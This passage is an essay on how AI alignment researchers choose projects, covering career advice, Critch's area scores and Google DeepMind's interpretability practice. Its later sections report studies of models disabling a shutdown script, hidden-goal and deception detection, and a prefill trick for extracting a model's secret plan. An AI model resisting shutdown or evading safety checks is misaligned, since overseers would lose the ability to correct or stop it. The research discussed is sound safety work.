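The harshest response to Perez's interview came from a commenter who thought other people shouldn't copy how he chooses projects. The commenter summarised his method as starting from what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what others are talking about. The commenter wrote that you would expect this to produce publications reliably, but with "basically-zero counterfactual impact". Someone else would probably have done something similar, and the work would be unlikely to change how people think about AI or build it.

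The first part of this complaint reflects a real tension in the method, because an easy question on a popular topic attracts other researchers as well as Perez. In his *Tips*, however, he says that researchers are almost never really "scooped", because so few people work on the same alignment problems. He thinks newcomers tend to see other people's work as closer to their own than it is. When another group does plan the same project, he prefers to join them or work on something else. And if another team would have got the same result nine months later, getting it now still has some value, especially if developers can use it on their next model.

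Perez conceded a lot in his reply to the commenter. He told people who don't like his research not to listen to his advice on choosing projects. He said he likes working backward too, and gave the sleeper-agents project as an example. But he believes at least some existing agendas are somewhat promising and too few people are carrying them out, so someone who works quickly and well could perhaps double the amount of good work on one of them. He says this approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas aren't promising or already get more work than they deserve.

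He guessed that the underlying disagreement was about whether a lack of ideas or a lack of execution limits progress in alignment. Suppose the field produces 20 good project ideas a year but has only enough teams to carry out five. A 21st idea would add nothing that year, while a sixth team would complete a project that would otherwise have waited. If the field instead had five ideas and 20 teams, another team could only duplicate someone's work or do something less useful, and the field would need people to look for better ideas.

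In a blog post that Perez recommended, the deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2017) argues that ideas, communication and implementation deserve equal credit for an idea's impact, because each is useless without the other two. If one person has all the ideas, 1,000 people communicate them and 1,000 implement them, the first person gets a third of the credit and each of the others gets 1/3,000. If many people have ideas and only one can implement them, that person gets the whole third for implementation. So it makes sense to look for whichever kind of work is scarce.

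However, Dettmers divides credit for what a group achieves together, which can differ from what one more person would add. If 1,000 people can already implement everything worth implementing, the next one adds nothing, though an equal split would still give them a small share. He also imagines a chain in which one person has the ideas, a second understands them and explains them to a third, and the third tells the world. He divides the credit using PageRank, a method for scoring the importance of points in a network, and the person in the middle gets the most, about 43 percent. Perez does similar work to that middle person when he turns a long discussion into an experiment, and this work doesn't fit neatly under either ideas or execution.

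Even if execution is scarcer than ideas, someone still has to decide which ideas are worth executing. A long list of untried proposals might mean that alignment needs more people like Perez, or that most of the proposals aren't very good. Perez and his critic probably disagree more about which explanation is right than about how to run a project.

### Working without a mentor

One of Perez's interviewers wondered whether his approach works only for people who already have good intuitions about alignment. Perez thought the question was fair, and later said that a purely bottom-up approach will probably be less effective for junior researchers unless they have a mentor who can give them a good direction or tell them whether their own is well motivated. This makes sense, because the approach depends so much on other people's judgement. He often sets the direction for people doing their first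 research project with him and judges them more on execution. Mentors also lead the projects in an Anthropic fellowship that lists him as a potential mentor.

Junior researchers would also find it hard to run two projects at once, as he did. He roughly estimates that a newcomer who spends 20 hours a week on a project achieves almost nothing, because reading, meetings and keeping up with the work take all that time. At 30 hours, they have about 10 left to contribute. He therefore advises them to stick to one project but keep talking to people about alternatives. If an alternative looks promising, they can write a two-page plan and perhaps pause their main project for a week to test it.

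Perez still thinks the bottom-up approach is underrated, and that many junior researchers make the opposite mistake. They spend a month or more reading about alignment, find a convincing critique of every idea, and lose the motivation to try any of them. He would rather they ran a one-hour experiment while asking people how to make it more relevant. A newcomer with nobody to ask can still run the experiment, but will find it much harder to tell whether the result matters.

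## The case for choosing early projects for what they teach

Perez's bottom-up method suits people who already have good judgement or a mentor who can supply it. Newcomers often have neither, and can instead choose their first few projects for what they will learn. Even a project whose result changes nothing can be worth doing if it builds career capital, meaning the skills, knowledge, reputation and contacts that make a person's later work more valuable.

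80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* warns that jobs in the field can be very hard to get, and you will probably need some career capital before you get one with much impact. Building it doesn't always take long. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move in from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

### What a beginner gets from a project

The obvious benefit is skill. If you replicate a published paper, you learn to implement an algorithm, work out why your version fails and interpret the results. Your result usually adds little, since the paper has already reported it.

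You also find out whether you are suited to the work. Richard Ngo thinks the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one matters more than most differences in impact between AI safety jobs. You can't discover your fit by reading, so he recommends starting with concrete work where you can quickly see how much progress you are making. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* quotes a rough test from DeepMind, which said it would probably want to interview an aspiring research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. That is a long test of fit, but much shorter than a PhD. The guide also suggests asking experienced people whether you are on track, and telling them how much it would help you to switch sooner if you aren't, so that they find it easier to be honest.

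A finished project is also evidence of ability, which can help with doctoral applications even if the project does not reduce the risk of extinction. By the guide's rough estimate, an applicant to one of the top 20 doctoral programmes in machine learning needs a workshop paper as first author and a conference paper as about third author. Publishing two papers so early takes some luck, according to the guide.

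Some projects also come with a person who will read your drafts and tell you what you got wrong. Most people who advise beginners consider this more important than the topic.

### Supervisor first, topic second

Ngo thinks a shortage of mentors is what limits alignment research, so someone with little research experience should mainly look for the best mentor they can find. Most of the best researchers and mentors don't work on alignment, so the search may lead outside the field. But because PhDs take years and advanced AI may arrive soon, he thinks the mentor should at least be excited about supervising some research relevant to alignment.

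*How to pursue a career* drops even this condition for early projects. It recommends finding a good supervisor who has time for you, usually not the most famous professor, and working on whatever interests them. An interested supervisor will give you lots of feedback, usually much more than you would get by insisting on your own idea. On this advice, a theory of impact plays almost no part in choosing a first project.

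In an online discussion of advice for young researchers, Rohin Shah guessed that more than 95 percent of students who start a PhD in AI at Berkeley, a very selective programme, arrive with bad project ideas. He thinks beginners often don't know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or lack the intuitions that come from hands-on research. Cleverness can't easily make up for these gaps. Even when a question has no experts to learn from, Shah thinks it may be worth spending about two years on unrelated research first. This is a strong version of the case for learning first, because the unrelated work may contribute nothing to the question.

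The advice also favours empirical work. Ngo sees many junior researchers who want to do "conceptual research", and tells them to assume it is useless until they turn it into code or theorems themselves. They can start sooner than they might think, because deep learning research requires good coding skills but only first-year undergraduate maths.

An AI governance researcher finishing his PhD gave another reason for empirical work. Beginners rarely produce brilliant theory, but they have more time than senior people and more enthusiasm for drudgery. He interviewed about 40 AI researchers, and people came to see him as an expert on certain topics. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, he spent a day collecting AI researchers' reactions on Twitter, although he was supposed to be doing something else. His colleagues were surprisingly excited by the collection, and he later made GPT-2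 a case study in his PhD.

### How much theory of impact does a beginner need?

The governance researcher thinks a beginner doesn't need a detailed theory of impact. He suggests imagining that the project reaches a strong and unexpected conclusion, then asking whether a government or an AI company should do anything differently. If not, the project probably isn't worth doing. This test takes five minutes and would rule out some projects that the "any topic, good supervisor" rule allows.

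*How to be an AI safety research engineer* also tells newcomers to use the ideas of more senior researchers, but warns that it is easy to get stuck in a direction that doesn't matter. It recommends laying out a theory of change and asking whether the whole subfield is a good use of time. Ngo tells people to look hard for the basic intuition behind a research direction, because complicated algorithms or mathematics may hide the lack of one.

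Much of the disagreement goes away if you ask what job the beginner is preparing for. Shah's *FAQ* (2021) for alignment researchers distinguishes leads, who set research agendas, from helpers, who carry out the projects. According to *How to pursue a career*, a lead needs to know a lot about alignment, while some jobs carrying out other people's projects hardly require it. Gleave writes in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that one of the best roles to fill is being one of the few people who can develop a compelling new agenda. Someone who hopes to do that has to learn to judge impact at some point, and can practise on their first project with little extra work. Even if their supervisor has already chosen the topic, they can write a page on how the work might help and ask the supervisor where the reasoning goes wrong.

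### Critch's two scores

Most of this advice treats learning as a single thing that any good project provides. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch instead asks how much you would learn in each area, and keeps the answer separate from the area's direct value. He scores ten existing areas out of ten for "helpfulness", meaning how far contributions to the area would help prevent an AI catastrophe. The score allows for the possibility that other people will use the results in harmful ways. He also scores educational value, which is how much more effective a researcher who worries about catastrophe would become by studying the area or contributing to it. These are eight of the ten:

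| Area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Systems that still work when conditions change | 1 | 4 |
| Preference learning | How systems can learn what people want | 1 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | AI agents that learn from reward while interacting | 2 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | What it means to have goals and act on them | 3 | 8 |
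| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines behave together | 6 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making collective decisions | 7 | 7 |
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a model | 8 | 6 |
| Accountability | Ways to hold AI systems to account | 8 | 3 |

Critch gives out-of-distribution robustness only 1 for helpfulness because companies need it anyway. They can't sell a system that breaks whenever conditions change, so he expects progress in this area mostly to help them release more AI sooner. He also thinks researchers in the area seldom reflect on society at length, and so don't see the consequences of the technology they help build.

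One commenter disputed the first reason, arguing that companies may weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. In that case, a breakthrough in robustness would make the systems they release more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in these decisions that companies would release systems about as reliable as before, only earlier. The score of 1 depends heavily on this claim.

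Critch still thinks robustness is worth studying. Suppose an AI system has performed some operation safely 1,000 times in a controlled setting, and you want to know whether it can do so a million times while the world around it changes. To be even 55 percent sure that all million operations will be safe, you have to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each one. Robustness researchers work on a version of this problem, because they can test a system only under present conditions and have to judge how it will behave under later ones. Critch also uses the area to think about how human society copes with changes in its surroundings, though he doubts that most robustness researchers think of it this way.

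Critch gives robustness a moderate 4 for educational value, although he called that value high in his reply to the commenter. He gives agent foundations 3 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value, a much wider gap. Contributions to agent foundations aren't reliably good because a better understanding of how people make decisions could, for example, help advertisers control public opinion. But Critch thinks the area does more than any other on his list to expose faulty assumptions about how to keep AI from destroying humanity.

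Critch rates accountability the opposite way, as very helpful but not very instructive. Across all ten areas, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.1. If his scores are roughly right, you can infer almost nothing about how much you would learn in an area from how helpful it is.

He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he made almost no allowance for what other researchers think. One reader pointed out that a low helpfulness score can mean either that an area does very little or that it does a lot of both good and harm. Shah's newsletter summary of the essay covered only the helpfulness scores because he thought people disagreed about those most. So the educational scores, which matter more to beginners, have received less scrutiny.

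Critch's educational value score is also narrower than career capital. It measures what an area teaches you about catastrophic risk, not whether you would find a good supervisor there or produce a paper. Agent foundations has the highest score, but most beginners would have found hardly anybody to teach them. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI, which had only a small staff working on it.

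### A two-period model

You can combine direct value and learning by dividing a career into a first project and everything after it:

V = D + p × L × b × g

V is the project's total value and D is its direct effect. L is the number of years left for later work, and p is the chance that you do this work in time for it to matter. You might not, for instance, because you leave the field or AI arrives sooner than you expected. b is the value of a year of later work without the project, and g is the fraction by which the project increases b.

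All the numbers below are invented. Suppose a beginner must choose between two year-long projects, one on an important topic with little supervision and the other on a topic that doesn't matter with an excellent supervisor. Let p be 0.6 and b be 1, so that the unit of value is a year's work by a trained researcher.

| Project | Direct value | Later gain | Total, 10 years left | Total, 2 years left |
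|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important topic, little supervision | 0.3 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Unimportant topic, excellent supervision | 0 | 20% | 1.20 | 0.24 |

The supervised project is worth twice as much as the important topic with ten years left, even though its result is worthless, but it is worth less with two years left. It gives up 0.3 in direct value and gains an extra 15 percent in each later year, so the two projects are equal when 0.3 = 0.6 × L × 0.15, where L is the number of years left. They break even at about 3.3 years.

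Since p and L appear only as a product, the beginner can decide using the number of useful years they expect to have. In this example, the supervised project is the better choice if they expect more than two. Suppose they think it equally likely that one year or ten years remain. The average is 5.5, and multiplying by 0.6 gives 3.3 useful years, so they should choose the supervised project even though there is an even chance that they will regret it. The model assumes that a year's work is worth the same whenever they do it. If a year's work now does more good than a year's work later, they would need to expect more than two useful years to break even.

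The break-even point also depends on what a beginner can achieve alone. The example assumes 0.3, or nearly four months of a trained researcher's work. If the true figure is 0.03, the break-even point falls to four months, and almost everyone should choose the supervisor. I expect most of the disagreement to be about this number, because Shah's estimate of beginners' ideas suggests a low figure, and people who trust young researchers' judgement would put it higher.

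### Does "I'm learning a lot" excuse anything?

Every project teaches something, so a researcher can defend almost any choice by pointing to what they learned. They are especially likely to do this when a project has produced nothing for two years. People can also tell a plausible story about the impact of almost anything, but claims about learning are even harder to disprove, because nobody else can see what the researcher has learned.

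In the model, however, a project gets credit only for what it teaches you beyond what the alternative would have. You also have to be able to say what you will learn. A claim like "I will be able to train and debug a language model, and this person will check my work every week" can turn out false within a few months, unlike "I will become a better thinker." A beginner who can't name the skill or the person teaching it should probably assume that the gain is small.

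### Skills that don't carry over

The second project may need different skills from the first. One reader of advice on technical preparation pointed out that alignment researchers are supposed to have a broad technical background, while PhD programmes mostly produce narrow ones. Students may learn broadly in their first year, but they specialise more and more until the thesis, when what they learn is very unlikely to help with a different kind of project. In the worked example, if only half of the 20 percent gain carries over, the two projects are equal even with ten years left.

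The skills that the field looks for can also change. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said that his safety team at Google DeepMind increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it", rather than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This meant more software engineering and less machine learning research, though he still valued research taste. Someone who had spent several years learning to write papers might have found that skill less useful there than they had hoped.

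But directly useful results can lose their value too, and perhaps faster. In the same interview, Shah recalled that two or three years earlier people had wanted to add more alignment research to training data so that models could help with it. The prevailing view had since nearly reversed, and people now preferred to filter this material out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safety measures. A project that produced a better collection of alignment texts would have lost most of its value, but the people who learned how training data affects a model could have moved on to filtering.

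Some of what a project teaches is useful outside technical research. *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* recommends early technical work to people who may end up in AI policy or strategy, because the work gives them a better sense of how AI abilities might develop and which safety research only looks useful.

### Learning the wrong taste

A more serious worry is that beginners will absorb their supervisor's idea of a good problem along with the skills. In the discussion where Shah gave his estimate, another reader argued that about three years is enough to retrain most people's intuitions a lot. He thought this was most dangerous when the question you care about has no experts but a similar one does, because you then replace your question with the one that has senior researchers and PhD programmes.

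His example was quantum mechanics. For decades, he suggested, young physicists who wondered what the theory really meant were told that this was a bad topic and that they should get on with calculating. They learned to admire difficult integrals and look down on simple questions about foundations. Much of quantum information theory could have come far sooner if they hadn't learned this. He thought many of them would have called the change an improvement if asked late in their PhDs, so researchers with this problem may not notice it themselves.

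Shah thought this sounded like a just-so story, though he said he didn't know enough about the subject to judge. He found it hard to imagine losing his own driving question this way, but accepted that it was a risk. He still thought the advice to learn from experienced people was good on balance.

The distribution of supervisors makes the risk worse. According to *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, the most important problems tend to be illegible, and so attract less mentorship and funding. If so, a beginner who goes where supervision is best will tend to end up working on less important problems, surrounded by people who find them interesting. This is the selection effect Wentworth describes, but it starts before the researcher has chosen anything for themselves.

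A little of this would cancel the benefit. If the supervised project makes someone 20 percent more productive, but their new habits lead them to problems that are 17 percent less important, their work will be about as useful as it would have been without the project.

Shah's suggestion of working in an unrelated area may have an advantage here. Students can more easily forget that they meant to do something else if they spend two years on a topic that sounds like alignment than if they spend them on computer vision, which they know isn't alignment. Either way, it would help students to write down their original question and why they care about it before starting, so that a later change of mind could at least be deliberate.

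### When there is less time

*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* gives a simple version of the last objection. Short timelines favour skills you can use immediately, and medium ones favour foundations that compound over years. It adds that you don't have to commit entirely to one timeline, because you can learn some skills of each kind.

You can also shorten the training. Suppose three months with the supervisor would give half of the 20 percent gain, since people often learn fastest at the start. Three months on the important topic would give a quarter of that project's benefits, which is 0.075 in direct value and a later gain of 1.25 percent. The break-even point is then about 1.4 years instead of 3.3. A beginner worried about time may not have to stop building skills, but they should probably avoid training that helps only after a five-year degree.

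Or they can look for a project that is both directly valuable and educational. A third option in the example might have a good supervisor and a fairly important topic, with a direct value of 0.2 and a later gain of 15 percent. It would be worth 0.38 with two years left, more than either of the others, and 1.10 with ten years left, only slightly less than the project with the best supervisor. It is the best of the three whenever between about 1.7 and 6.7 years remain. Critch's scores suggest that such projects exist, since human-robot interaction, computational social choice and interpretability all get at least 6 for both helpfulness and educational value.

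In the discussion of young researchers' ideas, Shah's critic cited a paper on mesa-optimisers, systems that arise during training and pursue goals of their own, as some of the best work by young alignment researchers. The critic thought it hadn't come from following career advice. Shah replied that its junior authors had talked a lot with researchers at MIRI and elsewhere while they wrote it. If so, they had both an important topic and experienced people to learn from. Projects like that are scarce, so many beginners won't be offered one.

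Some people may not need a training project. *AI safety technical research career review* suggests that a strong software engineer could apply immediately for empirical research jobs, even without a background in machine learning. Applying takes much less time than a year of building career capital, and a rejection might show the engineer which skill to work on first.

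## Rules that combine working backward with exploration

Perez works backward for some decisions and forward for others, and relies on his judgement to know when to switch, which is hard for a newcomer to copy. Google DeepMind's interpretability team offers something closer to a procedure in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post that Ngo criticised. The team distinguishes focused projects, which work backward from a goal, from exploratory projects, which start from curiosity but must pass a test to continue for long.

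Every so often the team's members think about strategy, pick some promising areas, and then look for projects within them, rather than reasoning from first principles before every project. In a talk the day after the post came out, Nanda said they start with everything they could do to help AGI go well, then narrow it to what is on the critical path, then to what interpretability researchers are especially good at, and finally to what they can study on today's models.

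The order of the filters matters because they are judgement calls, whereas filters that gave a clear yes or no would pass the same projects in any order. Someone who starts with what is easy to study may be too generous in judging whether it is important, which is Wentworth's streetlight problem. Asking about importance first gives some protection against this.

### From a goal to a task for today

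A focused project starts with a theory of change. The researcher then picks a North Star, a stepping-stone goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI. A North Star usually concerns future systems, which nobody can study directly, so the researcher also needs a proxy task on today's models to track progress toward it.

Suppose you want to catch an AI system scheming against its developers. Your North Star could be to find hidden goals in powerful future systems. As a proxy task, one group could train a secret goal into a current model and challenge another group to discover it. Or your North Star could be to detect deception, and your proxy task could be to catch a model lying about having faked its tests.

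The team admits that both proxies have problems. In the hidden-goal game, researchers had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could find the goal with little more than a clever search. To use lying as a proxy, researchers first have to find natural examples and establish that the model was really being deceptive.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the team, carried out a focused project to improve fine-tuning directly. One obstacle is that training data can contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For instance, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. The project's North Star was to control what a model learns despite such a cue. In the proxy task, every training example contained the cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without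 changing the data.

The team tried several datasets, and several methods that failed, before finding a method that worked. During training, this method removed the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept. The theory of change stayed the same throughout, though the team calls its history of the project "stylised", so the real history was probably messier.

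Success on this task doesn't show whether companies would use the method. In a companion post about theories of change, Google DeepMind's team notes that companies would have to change their standard training systems substantially to use methods like this. They would do so only if the benefits were large, and they can often get better data instead.

### Would success change your mind?

The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success at it would make them believe they had made progress on the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different task.

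Suppose you think a method has a 20 percent chance of working on future systems. If it would work on them, it has a 90 percent chance of passing today's proxy task, but even a method that wouldn't work has a 60 percent chance. A pass then raises your estimate only to about 27 percent. With a stricter task that such methods passed just 10 percent of the time, a pass would raise it to about 69 percent. A failure lowers the estimate to about 6 percent with the easier task and 3 percent with the stricter one. So failing a fairly easy task can still be reason to drop a method, even though passing it is only weak evidence that the method will work.

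The team's example of a bad proxy is a lie-detector test made up of explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". A detector could score very well on it and still miss every case of real strategic deception. The general danger is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. The team tells researchers to keep asking how the proxy could differ from what they care about, and to see what happens on different data.

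Researchers can also make a proxy stricter by handicapping themselves. People may be unable to judge a superhuman system's answers, so a researcher could imitate that situation by not reading a current model's answers and showing them only to a weaker model.

Sometimes there is no decent proxy. The team thinks it will be very important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but is too unsure what those models will look like to study the problem productively. In such cases it usually advises waiting, which does little harm if better proxies arrive well before the danger does but could do a lot of harm otherwise.

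### Exploration with a deadline

In an exploratory project, researchers base their decisions on curiosity. The team worries that this can trap them in interesting but unimportant problems, so it limits where they start and how long they continue.

Researchers should start in what it calls a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable under several theories of change. Examples include models that reason at length before answering, and deception or other worrying behaviour in models that people already use. A project in such a setting doesn't need a single confident theory of change. But according to the companion post, researchers should have at least one somewhat plausible story of how the project helps, and keep it in mind as they work.

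The team leaves out toy models, very small language models and "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a property they want to study. It worries that exploring these will turn up quirks that don't carry over to frontier systems. Projects on them can still be great, but they need a more convincing North Star and proxy task from the start.

One commenter thought this was the wrong way round for testing methods. Researchers can sometimes get secrets out of a current model by forcing its answer to begin with words like "My secret plan is", but the commenter expects this to work less well on smarter models that can recognize the trick. Training a current model to recognize it could test this, and that artificial model might provide better evidence about future models than an ordinary one would. The team's reply accepted artificial models for testing something narrow, but doubted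 that exploring them freely would lead to useful discoveries. The commenter basically agreed about free exploration, so a sensible rule is to explore real models and to build artificial ones when you know what you want to test.

The next limit is a time-box, whose length researchers set in advance. The team aims to get a good signal within two weeks about whether a direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no sign of promise. At least once every few days, researchers ask what the big idea is and whether they are stuck on a tangent. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that shows their insight is real, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one but want to carry on, they should time-box the extension and extend only once.

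In reply to objections, the team describes the rule more gently, as a check-in after which researchers can continue if they have ideas or see progress. The team also allows longer periods for slow work, such as designing new architectures, and is happy for researchers to try a second approach to the same hard problem. The rule is mainly meant to make continuing a deliberate choice, because researchers may otherwise drift.

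A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin is an example of this. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason, so they compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of the base model it came from, one word or word fragment at a time. Most were similar. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. When the researchers let the base model continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well too. They guessed that the base model could already do this but hadn't learned when to.

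The experiment to test this idea used a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answers and the reasoning model only occasionally made it backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The researchers chose this test after they had their idea, which the team allows. That freedom could be a problem, because researchers can pick a task they already know they will pass. The hybrid is fairly convincing because it could easily have failed. The team also wants the test to be about something other than interpretability's own concepts. A researcher who thinks they have found a model's representation of some idea should show that changing it alters what the model does.

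The team often recommends that people early in their careers mix working backward with exploration by picking a useful setting and a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days, and then keeping or changing the task. The team did this with records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, looking for strange behaviour and finding, among other things, a model expressing frustration. It says the work was much less productive before it had a North Star, or guiding goal, in mind.

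### The model that disabled its shutdown script

The team's best example of starting simple is its study of models that resist being shut down. A model solves maths problems in a terminal, requesting a new one each time. It receives a warning that requesting the next problem will cause it to be shut down before it finishes them all. The model can find and disable the shutdown script. Models sometimes do this even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

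This looks like an AI system protecting itself, which is one of the behaviours alignment researchers fear most. The team's North Star was to tell whether seemingly misaligned behaviour is really misaligned or has a harmless explanation. As the companion post explains, the two cases call for very different responses. If a company catches a model scheming, it should alert others and fix the problem thoroughly. If the model was only confused, the company should still take precautions but needn't panic.

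The researchers first read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, because analysing the internal workings of such a large model takes a lot of resources. The model seemed confused, because it had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown and couldn't do both. Sometimes it put the problems first. The researchers then changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute priority. After that, the model complied every time, and they investigated no further.

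The second step matters because a model's written reasoning might not reflect why it acted. If Gemini had been determined to stay running, a clearer instruction shouldn't have removed the behaviour, unless the model was only pretending to comply. The study can't rule that out, but nothing in the team's account suggests it, and the simple explanation predicted what happened.

The finding doesn't cover every model. Palisade, a research group that has also studied shutdown resistance, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind's researchers speculated that a model specialised for programming might treat the shutdown script as another coding puzzle. That may be right, but they couldn't test this harmless explanation, as they had tested similar ones on Gemini, because the Codex models are closed to outsiders.

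The team calls the Gemini study a first attempt at an easier version of the problem. In the hard version, the model schemes while avoiding detection, and reading its reasoning might help much less. The study is good evidence for trying low-effort methods first, but weaker evidence that the team could tell a schemer from a confused model in the hard version.

### Lindsey's looser approach

Jack Lindsey leads a five-person team at Anthropic that does similar work with fewer rules. As Google DeepMind's team describes it, the team takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries all sorts of things until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team's work on stopping a model from recognising tests began with someone wondering what would happen,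 though in hindsight it looks like a focused project.

Another project, led by Christina Lu under his supervision, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before finding that the main way the model's internal activity varied seemed to correspond to how much it was acting as the Assistant. This finding gave them their first objective tasks, such as testing whether holding this quantity high would make the model harder to trick into misbehaving.

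A strict two-week limit with one two-week extension might have ended this project before it found anything. Google DeepMind's team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had begun with proxy tasks. The team thinks Lindsey can safely relax the rules because his group, unlike most researchers, has excellent taste and is among the first to look inside new frontier models, where there is plenty left to discover.

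Whether the time-box is worthwhile depends mostly on how often good projects look unpromising after two weeks. In 48 weeks, you could make 24 two-week attempts or six eight-week ones. If each short attempt has a 5 percent chance of finding something good, each long one needs a 20 percent chance to produce as many good results on average. A 20 percent chance seems plausible for Lindsey's team, but less so for a student studying a model that hundreds of people have already examined. Nobody has counted how many abandoned projects would have succeeded, though, and a team that drops projects early will rarely find out.

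### When the metric takes over

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving a metric. Those who try to do both, it says, judge their work both by whether they learned something real about how the model works and by whether some safety metric improved. The second is much easier to see, so researchers gradually come to rely on it when deciding which research to continue. Interpretability researchers also do badly on it, because they do the extra work of looking inside the model while competing with people who don't.

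The writer's example is a method that uses one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. Its developers admit that the descriptions might include things the activity doesn't contain. A safety team could then read that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't. The writer thinks this method doesn't give real understanding and may not improve safety either.

There is some sign of the drift the writer fears. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) describes the theory of change for pragmatic interpretability as quickly building monitoring and control tools with measurable effects, and doesn't mention understanding models as a separate benefit. But this is an outside summary, and Google DeepMind's team gives understanding a larger role.

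The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding. The task could be finding a hidden goal or making any prediction that could turn out false, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. A good proxy task could also expose the flaw in the describing method. You could give the method activity whose contents you know and count how often it describes something that isn't there.

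This answer works for understanding that leads to a testable prediction fairly soon, but it doesn't help someone whose work might take five years to produce one. The team knows this, and would judge even the most ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks by what they let people do. The critic is right that this rule will end some research that is producing real understanding. The team and the critic disagree about how much of that research would eventually have proved useful.

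### One day a week for the whole problem

A time-box is good at ending projects that find nothing, but less good at ending projects that keep producing results nobody needs. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who spends much of his time on neuroscience, has a habit that works better for the second kind. One day a week, usually Friday, he holds what he calls "Solve The Whole Problem Day".

Byrnes pictures his work as a stack, with making AGI safe and beneficial at the top and his current task at the bottom. He learns nothing if he stays at the top, but he may lose track of why the work matters if he stays too long at the bottom, which he tends to do. So on Fridays he does no neuroscience. He goes back to the big question, looks for mistakes in his assumptions and reads people who share none of them. He can then get into details again, provided they belong to a different branch of the problem.

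Byrnes dreads most of these days at the start but is delighted by the end. The dread comes partly from having to interrupt something interesting, such as working out what a particular part of the brain does. He also prefers questions that definitely have answers, and while that brain region does something, the problem of controlling AGI may have no solution. His reluctance is a milder version of the flinching that Wentworth describes, and because the day is fixed, he can overcome the reluctance without having to notice it.

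Byrnes's habit takes a fifth of the working week, and he says only that it works for him. One reader was pretty sure they needed the opposite advice. Another reviews the whole stack whenever something important changes lower down. When one technique fails and a different one would solve a slightly different problem, this second reader checks whether the new problem still serves the original goal before switching. Perez made this kind of switch as an intern, when he moved from writing hard questions to finding models' failures. Reviewing only at such moments takes less time than a day a week, but it works only if you notice that the problem has changed.

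### Problems that many plans share

Wentworth's rule is for choosing a problem when you don't trust any plan. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), he contrasts a student who wants to become a doctor with someone in 1940 who wants to build an electronic amplifier out of solid materials. The student can follow a known series of steps, but the inventor can't, because nobody has built such an amplifier and the first plans rest on assumptions that will turn out to be wrong.

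Wentworth would have the inventor draw up several plans and look for "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many of them. Whatever the final design, the inventor will need to build prototypes quickly, measure electric fields inside odd materials, and find out what must stay constant to reproduce a strange result. Work on these problems might have pointed toward very pure silicon and the surfaces between different materials, which both turned out to be crucial.

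He chose his own topic, abstraction, this way. He had planned to align AI with human values, then decided it was probably better to aim for systems that accept correction. His research hardly changed, because he thought both plans required a better understanding of abstraction. He was also encouraged that two other researchers had reached similar problems from different directions. This is some evidence for his choice, though researchers in a small field may converge because they read one another's work.

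This resembles Google DeepMind's advice to start in a robustly useful setting, since both favor work that could be useful under several theories of change. But Wentworth doesn't ask for a result on a proxy task within weeks, and it is hard to think of a proxy task that his work on abstraction could have passed that early.

Some fields may not have a central bottleneck. In the comments under Wentworth's later essay *so you want to make marginal progress*, Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, pointed to medicine, computer chess and making current AI systems more capable, where people mostly improve many small parts that work well together. Wentworth replied that small improvements are enough only in fields that have already solved their big central problems. He is sure that alignment hasn't, and that new methods will replace today's before superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks AI systems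 might take over alignment research before today's methods are replaced, in which case improving those methods could matter a lot.

The essay compares research to planning a drive to Los Angeles before your friend Alice has picked the highway. Another commenter asked why you shouldn't plan for one highway if you think there is a 65 percent chance that she will take it, and switch if you are wrong. Wentworth agreed that this is fine if you know that much, but he was worried about cases where you don't know what the routes are.

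Suppose a solution that helps on only one route is worth 10 if people take that route, while a solution to a shared problem is worth 6 on any known route. If there is a 65 percent chance that people take the one route, the narrower solution is worth 6.5 on average, slightly more than the shared one. But if there is also an even chance that people will instead take a route nobody has thought of yet, the narrower solution's average value halves to 3.25. The shared solution is still worth 6 if the problem also comes up on the unknown route, but you can't check that in advance.

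## Does working backward narrow the search too soon?

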